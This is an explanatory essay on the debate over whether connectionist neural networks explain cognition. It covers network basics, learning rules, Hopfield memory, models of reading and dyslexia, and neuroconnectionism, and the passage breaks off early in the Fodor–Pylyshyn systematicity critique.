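# Do Distributed Neural Networks Explain Cognition? The Debate over Connectionist Models of the Brain

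## What a connectionist network is, and what it would mean for one to explain thinking

Connectionism tries to explain perception, memory, language and thought with networks of many simple units. The units loosely resemble neurons, and a network's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between them. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the approach since the 1980s, mostly by comparing it with an older view that *Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2024) describes as dominant in early cognitive science. On that view, people think by computing over structured symbols, much as a digital computer runs a program. Such a system is said to have a classical, or symbolic, architecture. Thomas and McClelland (2025) report that some theorists dismiss connectionism as a mere implementation of existing theories (an account of the lower-level machinery that carries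 them out), while others see it as a candidate to replace the classical theory of mind.

### Units, weights and activation

A connectionist network, or artificial neural network, is a set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit has an activation, a number that often ranges from 0 to 1 and changes as the network runs. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects another and whether it excites that unit (a positive weight) or inhibits it (a negative weight). The weight is roughly analogous to a synapse, the junction through which one neuron affects the next. The network computes a unit's activation by multiplying each sending unit's activation by the weight on its connection, adding up the products, and passing the sum through a simple activation function.

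Suppose a unit receives connections from three others, with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3. Its activation function is a step, so the unit is on (activation 1) if the sum exceeds a threshold of 0.65 and off (activation 0) otherwise. When the first two senders are on and the third is off, the sum is 0.9 and the unit turns on. When all three are on, the sum is 0.6 and the unit stays off. Many networks use a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a step. With the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the sum minus the threshold, the same two cases give activations of about 0.56 and 0.49. This graded response matters for training because the usual method has to calculate how a small change in a weight would alter the output.

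In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the work that revived connectionism, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) describe systems with "no executive or other overseer", in which the pattern of connections constitutes the system's knowledge. Input units take in signals from outside, output units send the result out, and hidden units sit between them. In a feedforward network, activation runs only from input to output, so the same input always produces the same output as long as the weights don't change. A recurrent connection sends activation back to an earlier layer or round a loop. Jeffrey Elman's networks of the early 1990s, for instance, copied the hidden units' activations into "context units" and fed them back in with the next word of a sentence, which gave the networks a rudimentary memory of the earlier words.

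Hidden units let a network compute functions that a single threshold unit cannot. One example is exclusive-or, which requires a unit to turn on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Since either input alone should turn the unit on, each weight must exceed the threshold. The threshold cannot be below zero, since the unit should be off when both inputs are off. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, so the unit wrongly turns on when both inputs are on. Adding one hidden unit solves the problem. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and a weight of 1 from each input, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 1 from each input and a weight of −2 from the hidden unit. When one input is on, the output unit's sum is 1, so it turns on. When both are on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off.

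### Learning from error

Nobody wants to set weights by hand. A network of 100 input units, each with a connection to all of 100 output units, already has 10,000 of them. For networks without hidden units, a rule that Rumelhart and McClelland credit to Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff in 1960, and call the delta rule, does the job:

change in weight = learning rate × error × input

The error is the target activation minus the actual one, the input is the activation of the sending unit, and the learning rate is a small constant. In the example above, all three senders were on and the unit was off. If it should have been on, the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, every weight rises by 0.1, to 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2. The sum is now 0.9 and the unit turns on. If one of the senders had been off, its weight would not have changed, because its input would have been zero.

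An older rule, from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 work, has no error term. It strengthens a connection in proportion to the product of the two units' activations, so units that are active together come to excite each other. The error-driven rule has the advantage that it eventually finds weights that master the training examples if any such weights exist, as the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proved.

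The guarantee no longer holds for networks with hidden units. Training examples give targets for the output units but not for the hidden units, so the error term is undefined for them. Backpropagation, the standard method for training layered networks, extends the rule by sending each output error back through the connections to work out how to change each weight. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described it in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, where one network with a single hidden unit learned exclusive-or in 558 passes through the four input patterns. Backpropagation can get stuck on a poor solution, though they found that this seldom happened in practice.

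### Local and distributed codes

A network also needs a coding scheme, a way for patterns of activation to stand for things. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) explains that the simplest scheme, a local representation, devotes one unit to each item. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps code many items. Here are four animals in both schemes, with 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off.

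| Animal | Local code (4 units) | Distributed code (6 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 |
| Salmon | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Trout | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 |

In the distributed code, the first four units represent the kind of animal and the last two distinguish members of the same kind, and no single unit represents "chimpanzee".

The choice of code affects what the network does with new information. Hinton and colleagues give the example of learning that chimpanzees like onions, after which most people would think it a little more likely that gorillas do too. We can add an output unit for "likes onions", whose activation is the weighted sum of its inputs, and start all its weights at zero. We then train it once on the chimpanzee, with a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Under the local code, the output becomes 0.1 for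 the chimpanzee and stays at 0 for everything else. Under the distributed code, the network generalises without any extra mechanism, because other animals share some of the chimpanzee's three active units. The weights from those units each become 0.1, so the output is 0.3 for the chimpanzee, 0.2 for the gorilla, 0.1 for the salmon and 0 for the trout.

If we also teach the network that gorillas do not like onions, and repeat the two lessons until the errors vanish, most of the weight ends up on the fifth unit, which separates chimpanzees from gorillas. This is roughly the result we want, since the taste for onions is now specific to chimpanzees. But salmon share that unit, so the output for salmon rises to 0.6 although nobody has taught the network anything about fish. Hinton and colleagues call this sort of unwanted transfer interference. It comes from the same overlap that produces useful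 generalisation, and the amount of each depends on the patterns.

Distributed coding is compatible with specialization within the brain. Hinton and colleagues expect different modules for very different kinds of content, with distributed patterns inside each module. The line between distributed and local coding is also not always sharp. If activation spreads from a "chimpanzee" unit to units for similar concepts, many units end up active in the local scheme too.

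### From logical neurons to deep networks

The idea of explaining thought by networks of idealised neurons goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts. They treated a neuron as a device that either fires or does not, and proved that nets of such neurons can compute logical expressions. One of their examples was a small net that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays longer. Their nets did not learn in any realistic sense. Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) made learning central. He called his position "connectionist" and held that the nervous system keeps information in connections and not in stored images of past stimuli. His perceptron, a network that learned to classify patterns, had a distributed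 memory, in that removing some of its cells would slightly weaken all its associations without abolishing any. Rosenblatt acknowledged that it could learn to name an object on the left, but that "name the object left of the square" was generally too hard because it requires recognising a relation.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured symbolic artificial intelligence, published *Perceptrons*. They proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot compute some simple functions, or need an impractically large number of fixed detectors to do so, and they doubted that anyone would find a way to train networks with more layers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the book helped to deprive connectionists of US defence research funding and left the field largely to their rivals for over a decade. Many readers took it as proof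 that the network approach had failed. *One AI or Many?*, an essay on The Daily Papert, points out that the proofs concerned one limited class of networks, and that the book misled readers by suggesting this class was central to connectionism. Connectionism revived in 1986 with *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which presented backpropagation, a method for training networks with hidden layers, along with models of speech perception, memory and the learning of English past tenses.

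The networks of that period were small, and training one to do something interesting could take days or weeks. Faster parallel processors removed much of that obstacle. From about 2012, deep networks, which have many hidden layers, improved rapidly at recognising objects and speech and at processing sentences. Today's large language models are also deep networks. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, trace much of the success of current AI, and of the discontent with it, to connectionism. Few researchers now call themselves connectionists, but the methods are widely used, and researchers in a programme called neuroconnectionism use trained deep networks to state and test theories of how the brain computes.

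### What would count as an explanation

Much of the disagreement over connectionism is about what a network explains if it behaves just as people do on some task. The vocabulary for this debate comes mostly from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr (1982) held that we have to understand any information-processing machine at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

Marr's computational level concerns what a machine computes and why. A cash register adds because of what we expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the machine performs the computation. The register might write the numbers as Arabic numerals, add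 the rightmost digits and carry. The level of implementation concerns what physical parts carry out the procedure. An electronic till and a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm with very different physical parts. Marr thought the levels were "coupled, but only loosely", so an explanation at one level can leave the others open. He also thought that studying neurons would bring no real understanding of their function without an analysis of the task they perform.

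McCulloch and Pitts had taken nearly the opposite view, writing that specification of the net would contribute to psychology "all that could be achieved in that field". Connectionists themselves have not always agreed on which level of explanation their models belong to. When the psychologist Donald Broadbent objected that distributed memory was a matter of implementation and so irrelevant to psychology, Rumelhart and McClelland answered that their models are theories of representation and algorithm that compete directly with other psychological theories. Yet Hinton and colleagues, in the same volume, call distributed representations "one way of implementing" more abstract schemes such as rule systems, though they add that these representations bring new capacities which the abstract schemes capture only roughly. *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, a paper in *Psychological Science*,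 distinguishes using networks to simulate existing theories from using them to find general principles of cognition. Success in simulating a theory is not evidence that networks can supply such principles.

There are four main positions in this debate. Connectionists hold that thought arises from distributed networks that learn, and that their models capture, at least in outline, how people perceive, remember and speak. Defenders of the classical architecture reply that thinking consists of applying rules to structured symbols. They argue that this is why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and that a network could at most implement such a system. Critics from neuroscience object that the models' units, wiring and learning methods are too unlike those of real neural circuits to show how a brain thinks. Other critics argue that a network can reproduce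 behaviour, or predict recordings of brain activity, without explaining either.

These positions are easy to confuse because three claims often appear together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* states within a few lines that the brain is a neural net, that connectionist models match what we know of neurology, and that they may offer an especially faithful picture of cognitive processing. Hardly anyone disputes that the brain is a network of connected cells. Whether the models resemble that network is a separate question, and a matter of degree. The same entry notes that most of them leave out the different kinds of neuron and the effects of neurotransmitters and hormones, and that backpropagation may need reverse connections that the brain lacks.

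Even if the brain is a network and the models resemble it closely, it does not follow that the resemblance explains cognition. The network could be running a symbolic program, in which case the program would be what explains cognition. Conversely, a model whose units are poor likenesses of neurons might still have the right algorithm. A good match to behaviour does not show which of these is true. McCulloch and Pitts noted in 1943 that different nets could have produced the illusion of heat they discussed, so the inference from behaviour to the net behind it "is not unique", although only one such net actually exists.

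## The case that distributed networks explain cognition

Different networks can produce the same behaviour, so a network that imitates one human behaviour is weak evidence that the brain works the same way. Connectionists therefore base their argument on several features of human thinking that distributed networks have without each being built in separately. People can recall a whole event from a fragment of it. They extend what they know to similar cases, as the network in the last section did with chimpanzees, gorillas and onions. They weigh many clues at once, often lose abilities by degrees when the brain is damaged, and learn skills from experience that they could not state as rules. In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton hoped that networks would offer accounts of cognition that were both "computationally sufficient and psychologically accurate", meaning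 that the models had to be able to do the task and to do it as people do, including their mistakes.

### Recalling a whole from a part

A computer usually finds a stored item by its address, the place where a program put it. People usually recall something from part of its content, such as a few notes of a song. Researchers call a memory that works this way content-addressable. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave the example of a journal reference. Such a memory should return the whole reference from one author's surname and the year, even if the surname is misspelled.

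In Hopfield's network every unit can connect to every other, with the same weight in both directions. The units are on-off threshold units like those in the last section, and each one updates at random moments. Storing a pattern raises the weight between any two units that have the same value in it and lowers the weight between any two that differ. This is a form of Hebb's rule, and it needs only one exposure to the pattern.

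The arithmetic is easiest if "on" is +1, "off" is −1 and every threshold is 0. Suppose a network of eight units stores two patterns, A and B. The weight between two units is the product of their values in A plus the product of their values in B, and no unit connects to itself. Units 1 and 3 are both +1 in both patterns, so their weight is 1 + 1 = 2. Units 1 and 2 agree in A and differ in B, so their weight is 1 − 1 = 0. The network then receives pattern A with its first unit wrong.

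| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pattern B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Weight to unit 1 | none | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| A with unit 1 flipped | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Contribution to unit 1's sum | none | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

The sum for unit 1 is 6. That is above 0, so the unit switches to +1 and the network is back at A. The sums for the other seven units already have the right sign, so it doesn't matter if some of them update first.

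The network still recalls A after losing any single connection. If we cut the connection between units 1 and 3, for example, the sum drops to 4 and unit 1 still switches. If we also cut the connection between units 1 and 6, the sum drops to 2, which is still enough. The error stays only if unit 1 loses all three of its working connections, which brings the sum to 0.

Two errors are harder to correct. If units 1 and 3 are both wrong, the network returns to A when one of them updates before units 6 and 8 do. If unit 6 or 8 updates first, the network ends up at the reverse of B, which is also stable because reversing every unit leaves all the products unchanged. The starting point is equally close to A and the reverse of B, differing from each in two units.

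Hopfield showed that such a network always settles because every switch lowers a quantity he called the energy. To calculate it, he multiplied the weight between each pair of units by the values of the two units, added up the results over all pairs and reversed the sign. In our example, the energy is −12 for the faulty pattern and −24 for A. Stored patterns are therefore like the bottoms of valleys, and the network rolls down into one from anywhere on the surrounding slopes. A state that the network settles into from similar states is called an attractor.

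In simulations with 30 units and five random patterns, the network reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time when up to five units were wrong, but only about 20% of the time when twelve were wrong. Hopfield put the storage limit at only about 0.15 patterns per unit. A network of 100 units recalled five patterns almost perfectly but lost about half when given fifteen. Adding many more makes every pattern irretrievable unless old ones fade. According to *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding*, newer versions store far more, and the attention mechanism in today's language models is mathematically a special case of them.

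Hopfield knew that real neurons are not on-off switches with symmetrical connections, and he answered with an analogy from physics. Sound waves need collisions between molecules, but almost any law for the force between molecules will produce them. Recall from a fragment might likewise not depend on the details of the neurons. His simulations give this some support, since memories stayed stable even when connections ran only one way. They do not show that the brain contains such a memory, but Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, suggest area CA3 of the hippocampus as a candidate.

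### Weighing many clues at once

Suppose spilled ink covers part of the last letter of WOR_, so that it could be a K or an R. Readers still see WORK without effort. In McClelland and Rumelhart's interactive activation model (1981), units for letters and units for words excite each other. The K and R units both become partly active. The unit for WORK receives activation from all four letters and sends activation back to K, but R gets no such support because WORR is not a word, so the model settles on K. Mayor, Gomez and colleagues (2014), in *Connectionism coming of age*, point to the experimental result behind the model, which is that people detect a letter faster inside a word than on its own or in a non-word. This is puzzling if readers must identify the letters before the word.

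The model is good evidence for two-way, parallel processing, but not for distributed representation, because it gives each letter and each word its own unit. Connectionists usually defend the two ideas together, so this distinction is easy to miss.

The brain's speed is another reason to think it processes information in parallel. Neurons take a few thousandths of a second to respond, and people recognise a word in a few tenths of a second. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman concluded that the brain has time for only about a hundred consecutive steps, so it must do a great deal at each one. The brain could still process symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that classical systems can also satisfy many constraints at once, and that connectionists claim only that networks do so more naturally. It also argues that networks are well suited to concepts that have exceptions.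 Defining tigers as large black and orange felines excludes albino tigers, whereas a network can learn the statistical tendency without an exceptionless definition.

### Reading aloud

English spelling is a good test of what learning from examples can do, because it is only partly regular. GAVE, SAVE and CAVE rhyme, but HAVE doesn't rhyme with them. In the 1980s many psychologists held dual-route theories, which said that readers need rules to turn letters into sounds, including in made-up words such as MAVE, and a mental dictionary for exceptions such as HAVE. Seidenberg and McClelland (1989), in *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*, built a network that had neither rules nor a dictionary.

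Seidenberg and McClelland's network had 400 units for spelling, 200 hidden units and 460 units for sound. The spelling units coded letters in groups of three, so MAKE was coded as _MA, MAK, AKE and KE_, with each group spread over about 20 units. The researchers used backpropagation to train the network on 2,897 words, nearly all of one syllable. They ran 250 passes, and in each pass a common word was more likely to appear than a rare one.

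After training, the network's output was closest to the target pronunciation for all but 77 words (2.7%). The experimenters had entered the wrong pronunciation for 14 of the 77, and in five of these cases the network produced the right one anyway. For example, it was trained on the wrong final sound for JAYS, but the influence of words like DAYS outweighed the mistake. In another 14 cases the network made an error that children also make, giving an irregular word a regular pronunciation, such as SPOOK with the vowel of BOOK.

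The network computes its answer in a single sweep, so it has no reaction time to compare with people's. Seidenberg and McClelland instead used an error score, the sum of the squared differences between the actual and correct activations of the sound units. They assumed that people can start speaking sooner when the sound pattern is clearer. When Roman Taraban and McClelland timed adults reading aloud, rare exception words took 32 milliseconds longer than rare regular words. For common words the difference was only 13 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant. The network's error scores for the same words also showed a larger effect for rare words. Across 14 comparisons from eight experiments, the size of the effect in readers had a correlation of .915 with its size in the network.

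The way the network learns also suggests a reason for the interaction. Each encounter with a word adjusts the weights to improve the network's output for that word. SAVE and CAVE move many of the same weights in the same direction as GAVE, so a regular word benefits from practice on its neighbours even if it is rare. A common exception gets enough practice of its own, but a rare exception has neither enough practice nor helpful neighbours. Fast readers have probably met the rare words more often, which would also explain why, in one of the experiments, the exception effect for rare words was 2 milliseconds in the fastest group of readers and 44 in the slowest.

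THE is more than 69,000 times as common as RAKE in print, but Seidenberg and McClelland presented it to the network only about ten times as often, partly to save computing time. They report that the main results held up in a further run with a wider range of frequencies.

Derek Besner and colleagues made a more damaging complaint in 1990, when they found that the network was much worse than skilled readers at pronouncing made-up words. Dual-route theorists could have predicted this, since they hold that a network without rules can at best imitate the dictionary. Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996), in *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading*, accepted the finding but blamed the coding scheme. Because it coded letters in groups of three, what the network learned about the M in MAKE carried over to MADE but only weakly to SMALL, so it had to learn much the same fact several times.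 They replaced the groups with separate units for individual letters and common letter combinations before, in and after the vowel. The new network learned regular words and exceptions, including rare exceptions, and read made-up words as well as skilled readers do. In another version, activation circulated until the network settled into an attractor, and the time it took to settle reproduced the reading times directly, without the error score.

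This refutes the claim that one mechanism *cannot* handle both exceptions and made-up words, but it doesn't show that people have only one. The modellers also redesigned the code by hand to make the repair, so they may have built some of the rules into it. A network by Bullinaria, then at the University of Edinburgh, makes that less likely because it worked without elaborate input and output codes. Its best versions correctly read every word on Seidenberg and McClelland's training list and more than 95% of a standard set of made-up words. Plaut concludes from this line of work that knowledge of language is "inherently graded", with no sharp boundary between words that follow rules and words that don't. A later section discusses the same dispute over a network that learned English past tenses.

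### Reading after brain damage

If a network models how people read, damaging it should produce the same reading errors as damage to the brain. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) discusses a reading disorder in which patients make errors of meaning, such as reading RIVER as "ocean". Almost all of these patients also confuse words that look alike, and some of their errors resemble the correct word in both appearance and meaning, such as reading SHIRT as "skirt". To explain this pattern, a theory with separate stages for visual form and meaning seems to need damage at both stages in almost all patients, which would be a strange coincidence.

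In 1991 Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice showed that damage in one place could be enough to produce the characteristic mixture of errors. They trained a network to produce the meanings of 40 short written words from five categories, such as animals and foods. It had 28 units for letters, 40 hidden units and 68 units for features of meaning. Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged activation with the meaning units, so that each word's meaning became an attractor, like pattern A in Hopfield's network. Hinton and Shallice then removed units or connections, or added noise to the weights. Damage to virtually any part of the network produced errors of meaning, visual errors and mixed errors. After severe damage the output was often too poor to identify the word but good enough to identify its category.

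Attractors explain why visual and semantic errors occur together. Networks tend to give similar outputs to similar inputs, so CAT and COT start at nearby points in the space of meanings, and the clean-up units then move each towards its own attractor. Damage shifts the starting points or the boundaries of the region that leads to each attractor. When given CAT, the network may then settle on the meaning of COT, which looks similar, or of DOG, which has a similar meaning. A word that is similar in both respects is the most likely error.

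Plaut and Shallice varied the network's design to find out which choices mattered. They traced the pattern to distributed codes for spelling and meaning, gradual learning from error, attractors for meanings, and richer meanings for concrete words than for abstract ones. They took the last assumption from earlier theories and needed it to explain why patients read concrete words better. Because the network had a tiny vocabulary and hand-picked features of meaning, it is much better evidence that one injury can cause the whole pattern than evidence of where the injury lies in any patient.

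Surface dyslexia fitted less neatly. Patients with this disorder can read made-up words but regularise exceptions, so that SEW becomes "sue". When Plaut and colleagues damaged their 1996 attractor network, it gave only a limited account of this pattern. They did better with a network that had learned to pronounce words with support from their meanings, and so relied partly on that support for exceptions. As they acknowledge, this brings them closer to their opponents, because their final account has two pathways, one through sound and one through meaning. However, both pathways work on the same principles, and the work is divided between them by degree. Relearning after brain damage may also account for part of what clinicians see, which Welbourne and Lambon Ralph tested in *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage* by retraining a damaged copy of the 1996 model.

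### The neuroconnectionist programme

Networks of the 1980s and 1990s usually took inputs that the modeller had already coded, such as letters. Present-day neuroconnectionist networks often take raw images or sounds, and researchers compare them with brain recordings as well as behaviour. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) sets out what such a network is supposed to explain. Training sets the weights, but the modeller chooses four things, each corresponding to a question about the brain.

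| The modeller's choice | Question about the brain | Example of a change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: which connections are possible | What structure exists before learning? | Add recurrent connections |
| Input: what the network learns from | What does experience contribute? | Replace still photographs with video |
| Objective: what training improves | Why do neurons in an area respond to what they do? | Drop the human-made labels |
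| Learning rule: how the weights change | How does the brain adjust its connections? | Replace backpropagation with a more local rule |

Some of these choices are unavoidable. Even if each connection could only be present or absent, eight fully interconnected units would allow 2^64 wiring patterns, more than 18 quintillion. An architecture reduces the number of possible patterns. In a convolutional network, for example, units across the image share the same weights, so the network can detect a feature everywhere once it has learned to detect it in one place. Researchers who explain cognition this way claim that a system with a particular wiring and experience, trained towards a particular goal, comes to respond as the brain does, and that a system lacking any one of these does not.

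Doerig and colleagues defend the programme using ideas from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions that they don't test directly and a surrounding belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they test and replace. The neuroconnectionist core is that artificial neural networks, defined by the four choices above, are the best way to understand brain computation. A claim such as "feedforward convolutional networks are good models of human vision" belongs to the belt.

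Tiny changes to an image can fool many networks but not people. For Doerig and colleagues, this failure means only that present networks lack some mechanism. They call such failures signposts, not roadblocks. A strict follower of Karl Popper, who held that scientists should reject a theory once it fails a test, might instead conclude that networks are bad models of vision. The reasoning of Doerig and colleagues goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who noticed in 1906 that a theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether the theory or one of the assumptions is wrong. For example, when planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet.

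Doerig and colleagues argue that scientists can still abandon a core with this much protection, as physicists eventually abandoned Newton's theory of gravity for general relativity. The decision depends on the programme's record over time. A programme is progressive if it keeps making new predictions and experiments confirm some of them, and degenerating if it only patches old failures or repeatedly confirms the same ideas.

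Researchers have used networks to design images that make particular neurons fire more strongly than any natural image did. Pinglei Bao and colleagues took the late layers of a network trained to classify objects and reduced their activity to a few dimensions, which gave a kind of map of objects. Neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, an area that handles object recognition, responded along the axes of this map, including neurons in a "no-man's land" whose preferences nobody had been able to describe.

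Other items on their list are weaker evidence by Lakatos's standard. Researchers added recurrent connections after feedforward networks failed to match the timing of brain activity, and they turned to learning without labels after critics pointed out that children don't see millions of labelled pictures. Both changes improved the models, but a repair counts as progress only if it goes on to predict something new, and the standard has no deadline for this.

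The breadth of the core is a bigger problem. Networks can in principle implement symbolic systems, so Doerig and colleagues treat the apparent lack of symbols in current models as one more signpost. The programme could therefore survive even the discovery that people think by manipulating symbols, as long as a network was the best way to model how they do it. Its successes are good reasons to keep building networks, but they do little to decide between connectionists and defenders of the classical architecture. To decide between them, specific hypotheses in the belt have to do better than specific symbolic rivals.

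### The new associationism

Recent artificial intelligence has revived associationism, the much older view that animals and people learn by gradually strengthening and weakening associations through experience, with much the same mechanism at work in every domain. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that deep learning supports a modest version of this view. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, an animal adjusts the associative strength of each stimulus according to the gap between what it expected from all the stimuli together and what happened. The psychologist Robert Rescorla observed in 1988 that this is virtually identical to the delta rule, which is used to train neural networks.

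Rothschild's main evidence is that systems that look very different are built around one kind of learning, in which outputs are corrected towards a target. A language model predicts a missing word, and the target is the original word. An image generator learns to estimate the noise added to a picture in training, and the target is that noise. A game-playing program can learn to predict how promising a position is, with its own later estimates as the targets. In each case, much of the achievement was recasting the problem so that this kind of learning could work on it.

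The argument is most persuasive as a reply to the objection that distributed networks cannot explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. The philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" to think so. Rothschild thinks this objection is no longer plausible, now that networks beat people at chess and Go and solve Mathematical Olympiad problems. That seems right, since networks must be powerful enough to produce such abilities if they already do. It doesn't follow that people acquired the abilities in the same way, and Rothschild doesn't claim that they did. Rothschild makes the argument explicitly conditional on AI systems being useful models of human learning, and acknowledges that they train on far more data than any person encounters, with algorithms that have no known biological counterpart.

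Rothschild also limits how much associationism the argument supports. Training may be gradual and associative, but the trained system can do things when used that look much more like reasoning. The successes also depend on architectures well beyond anything associationists imagined, such as convolutional networks and transformers (the design behind today's language models). And a learning mechanism that works in every domain is compatible with innate biases in some of them, such as number or spatial reasoning, so the argument doesn't show that the mind starts as a blank slate.

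Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature", since animals such as squirrels are not given labelled examples. Rothschild agrees that nature probably doesn't provide ready-made labels, but replies that a brain may be able to make its own. If it constantly predicts what it will sense next, it can use what it then senses as the target. There is evidence for something similar with reward, since dopamine signals in mammals track the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it received.

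## The case that thinking needs symbols, which networks could at most implement

Critics accused connectionists of reviving associationism long before deep learning. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that association had already failed as a theory of thought and that networks with hidden units would fail for the same reason. The article drew more than 3,000 citations in about thirty years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and much of the later dispute is about whether its argument works.

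Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with connectionists that the mind contains representations and that neurons carry out all its processes. They also pointed out that a classical system can do many things at once and needs neither a central executive nor explicitly stored rules, though it does need explicit symbols for its processes to act on. They disagreed with connectionists about how representations relate to one another. In a network, they said, the only basic relation between two representations is that one affects the activation of the other, whereas in a classical system one representation can also be part of another.

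A network could infer "A" from "A and B" by having a unit for each, connected so that turning on the "A and B" unit turns on the "A" unit. A classical machine could have a rule that writes P whenever a string of the form "P and Q" appears. The string "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the rule works on any string of that form, however complicated P and Q are. The network's "A and B" unit has no such parts, and the network would run exactly as before if we swapped the labels in our diagram of it. Fodor calls the system of representations in a mind that works like the classical machine a language of thought. These representations have parts, their meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together, and the mind's processes respond to that arrangement.

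### The argument from what people can think

The older version of the argument starts from *productivity*. People can understand indefinitely many sentences, and presumably think the thoughts they express, with a finite brain. The obvious way to do this is to combine a finite stock of parts using rules that can apply repeatedly. Nobody understands infinitely many sentences, but people do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that they are limited by memory and attention rather than by what they know. A computer can be given more memory without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the network.

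Connectionists could reject the premise that the mind's capacity is in principle unlimited. Rumelhart and McClelland did, arguing that people are very bad at sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that other nested sentences are easy, such as the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. Still, they did not want their case to depend on this idealisation, so they relied mainly on a weaker premise.

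That premise is *systematicity*, the fact that anyone who can think one thought can think its rearrangements. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". If we learned our native language from a phrase book, we could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic too, and were prepared to bet that no animal could learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, yet be unable to learn the reverse. We should expect systematicity if a thought and its rearrangement consist of the same parts, but it is a mystery if each thought is a separate unit.

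The argument from *inferential coherence* is similar. People who can infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". One classical rule covers both cases. In a network with a unit for each premise, the two inferences need separate connections, so the architecture allows a mind to make one without being able to make the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated this kind of arbitrary gap with an imagined mind that could simplify only the premises it had acquired on Tuesdays.

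Connectionists might reply that they can always build networks with both connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this reply was inadequate, because a theory of the mind has to explain why minds are systematic, and the only mechanism then known was classical.

A natural repair is to give the network features that combine a person with a role, such as John-as-agent and Mary-as-patient (the agent does the loving and the patient receives it). These features distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but they can fail when a sentence has two clauses. For example, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" have the same features. Features like "agent of loving Mary" would fix this example, but the network would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences. And if John-as-agent and John-as-patient are both basic features, they are no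 more related to each other than to "has a handle", so systematicity is still unexplained.

According to this argument, a network without structured representations cannot explain these facts about thought. A network that has them, along with processes that respond to their structure, would be implementing a symbol system and would offer no rival theory of the mind.

The systematicity premise is very plausible for simple sentences about John and Mary, but it is hard to state in general. Fodor and Pylyshyn were unsure how systematic natural languages are. Idioms are an exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help much with "kicked the bucket". The philosopher Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that attempts to define systematicity carefully end in either trivialities or falsehoods. These problems are a good reason not to call systematicity a law too quickly, but the simple cases still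 need an explanation.

### Binding names to roles

Some connectionists tried to show that networks can have structured representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that so many had tried this that structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Smolensky (1990) made the most general proposal in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, work he began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

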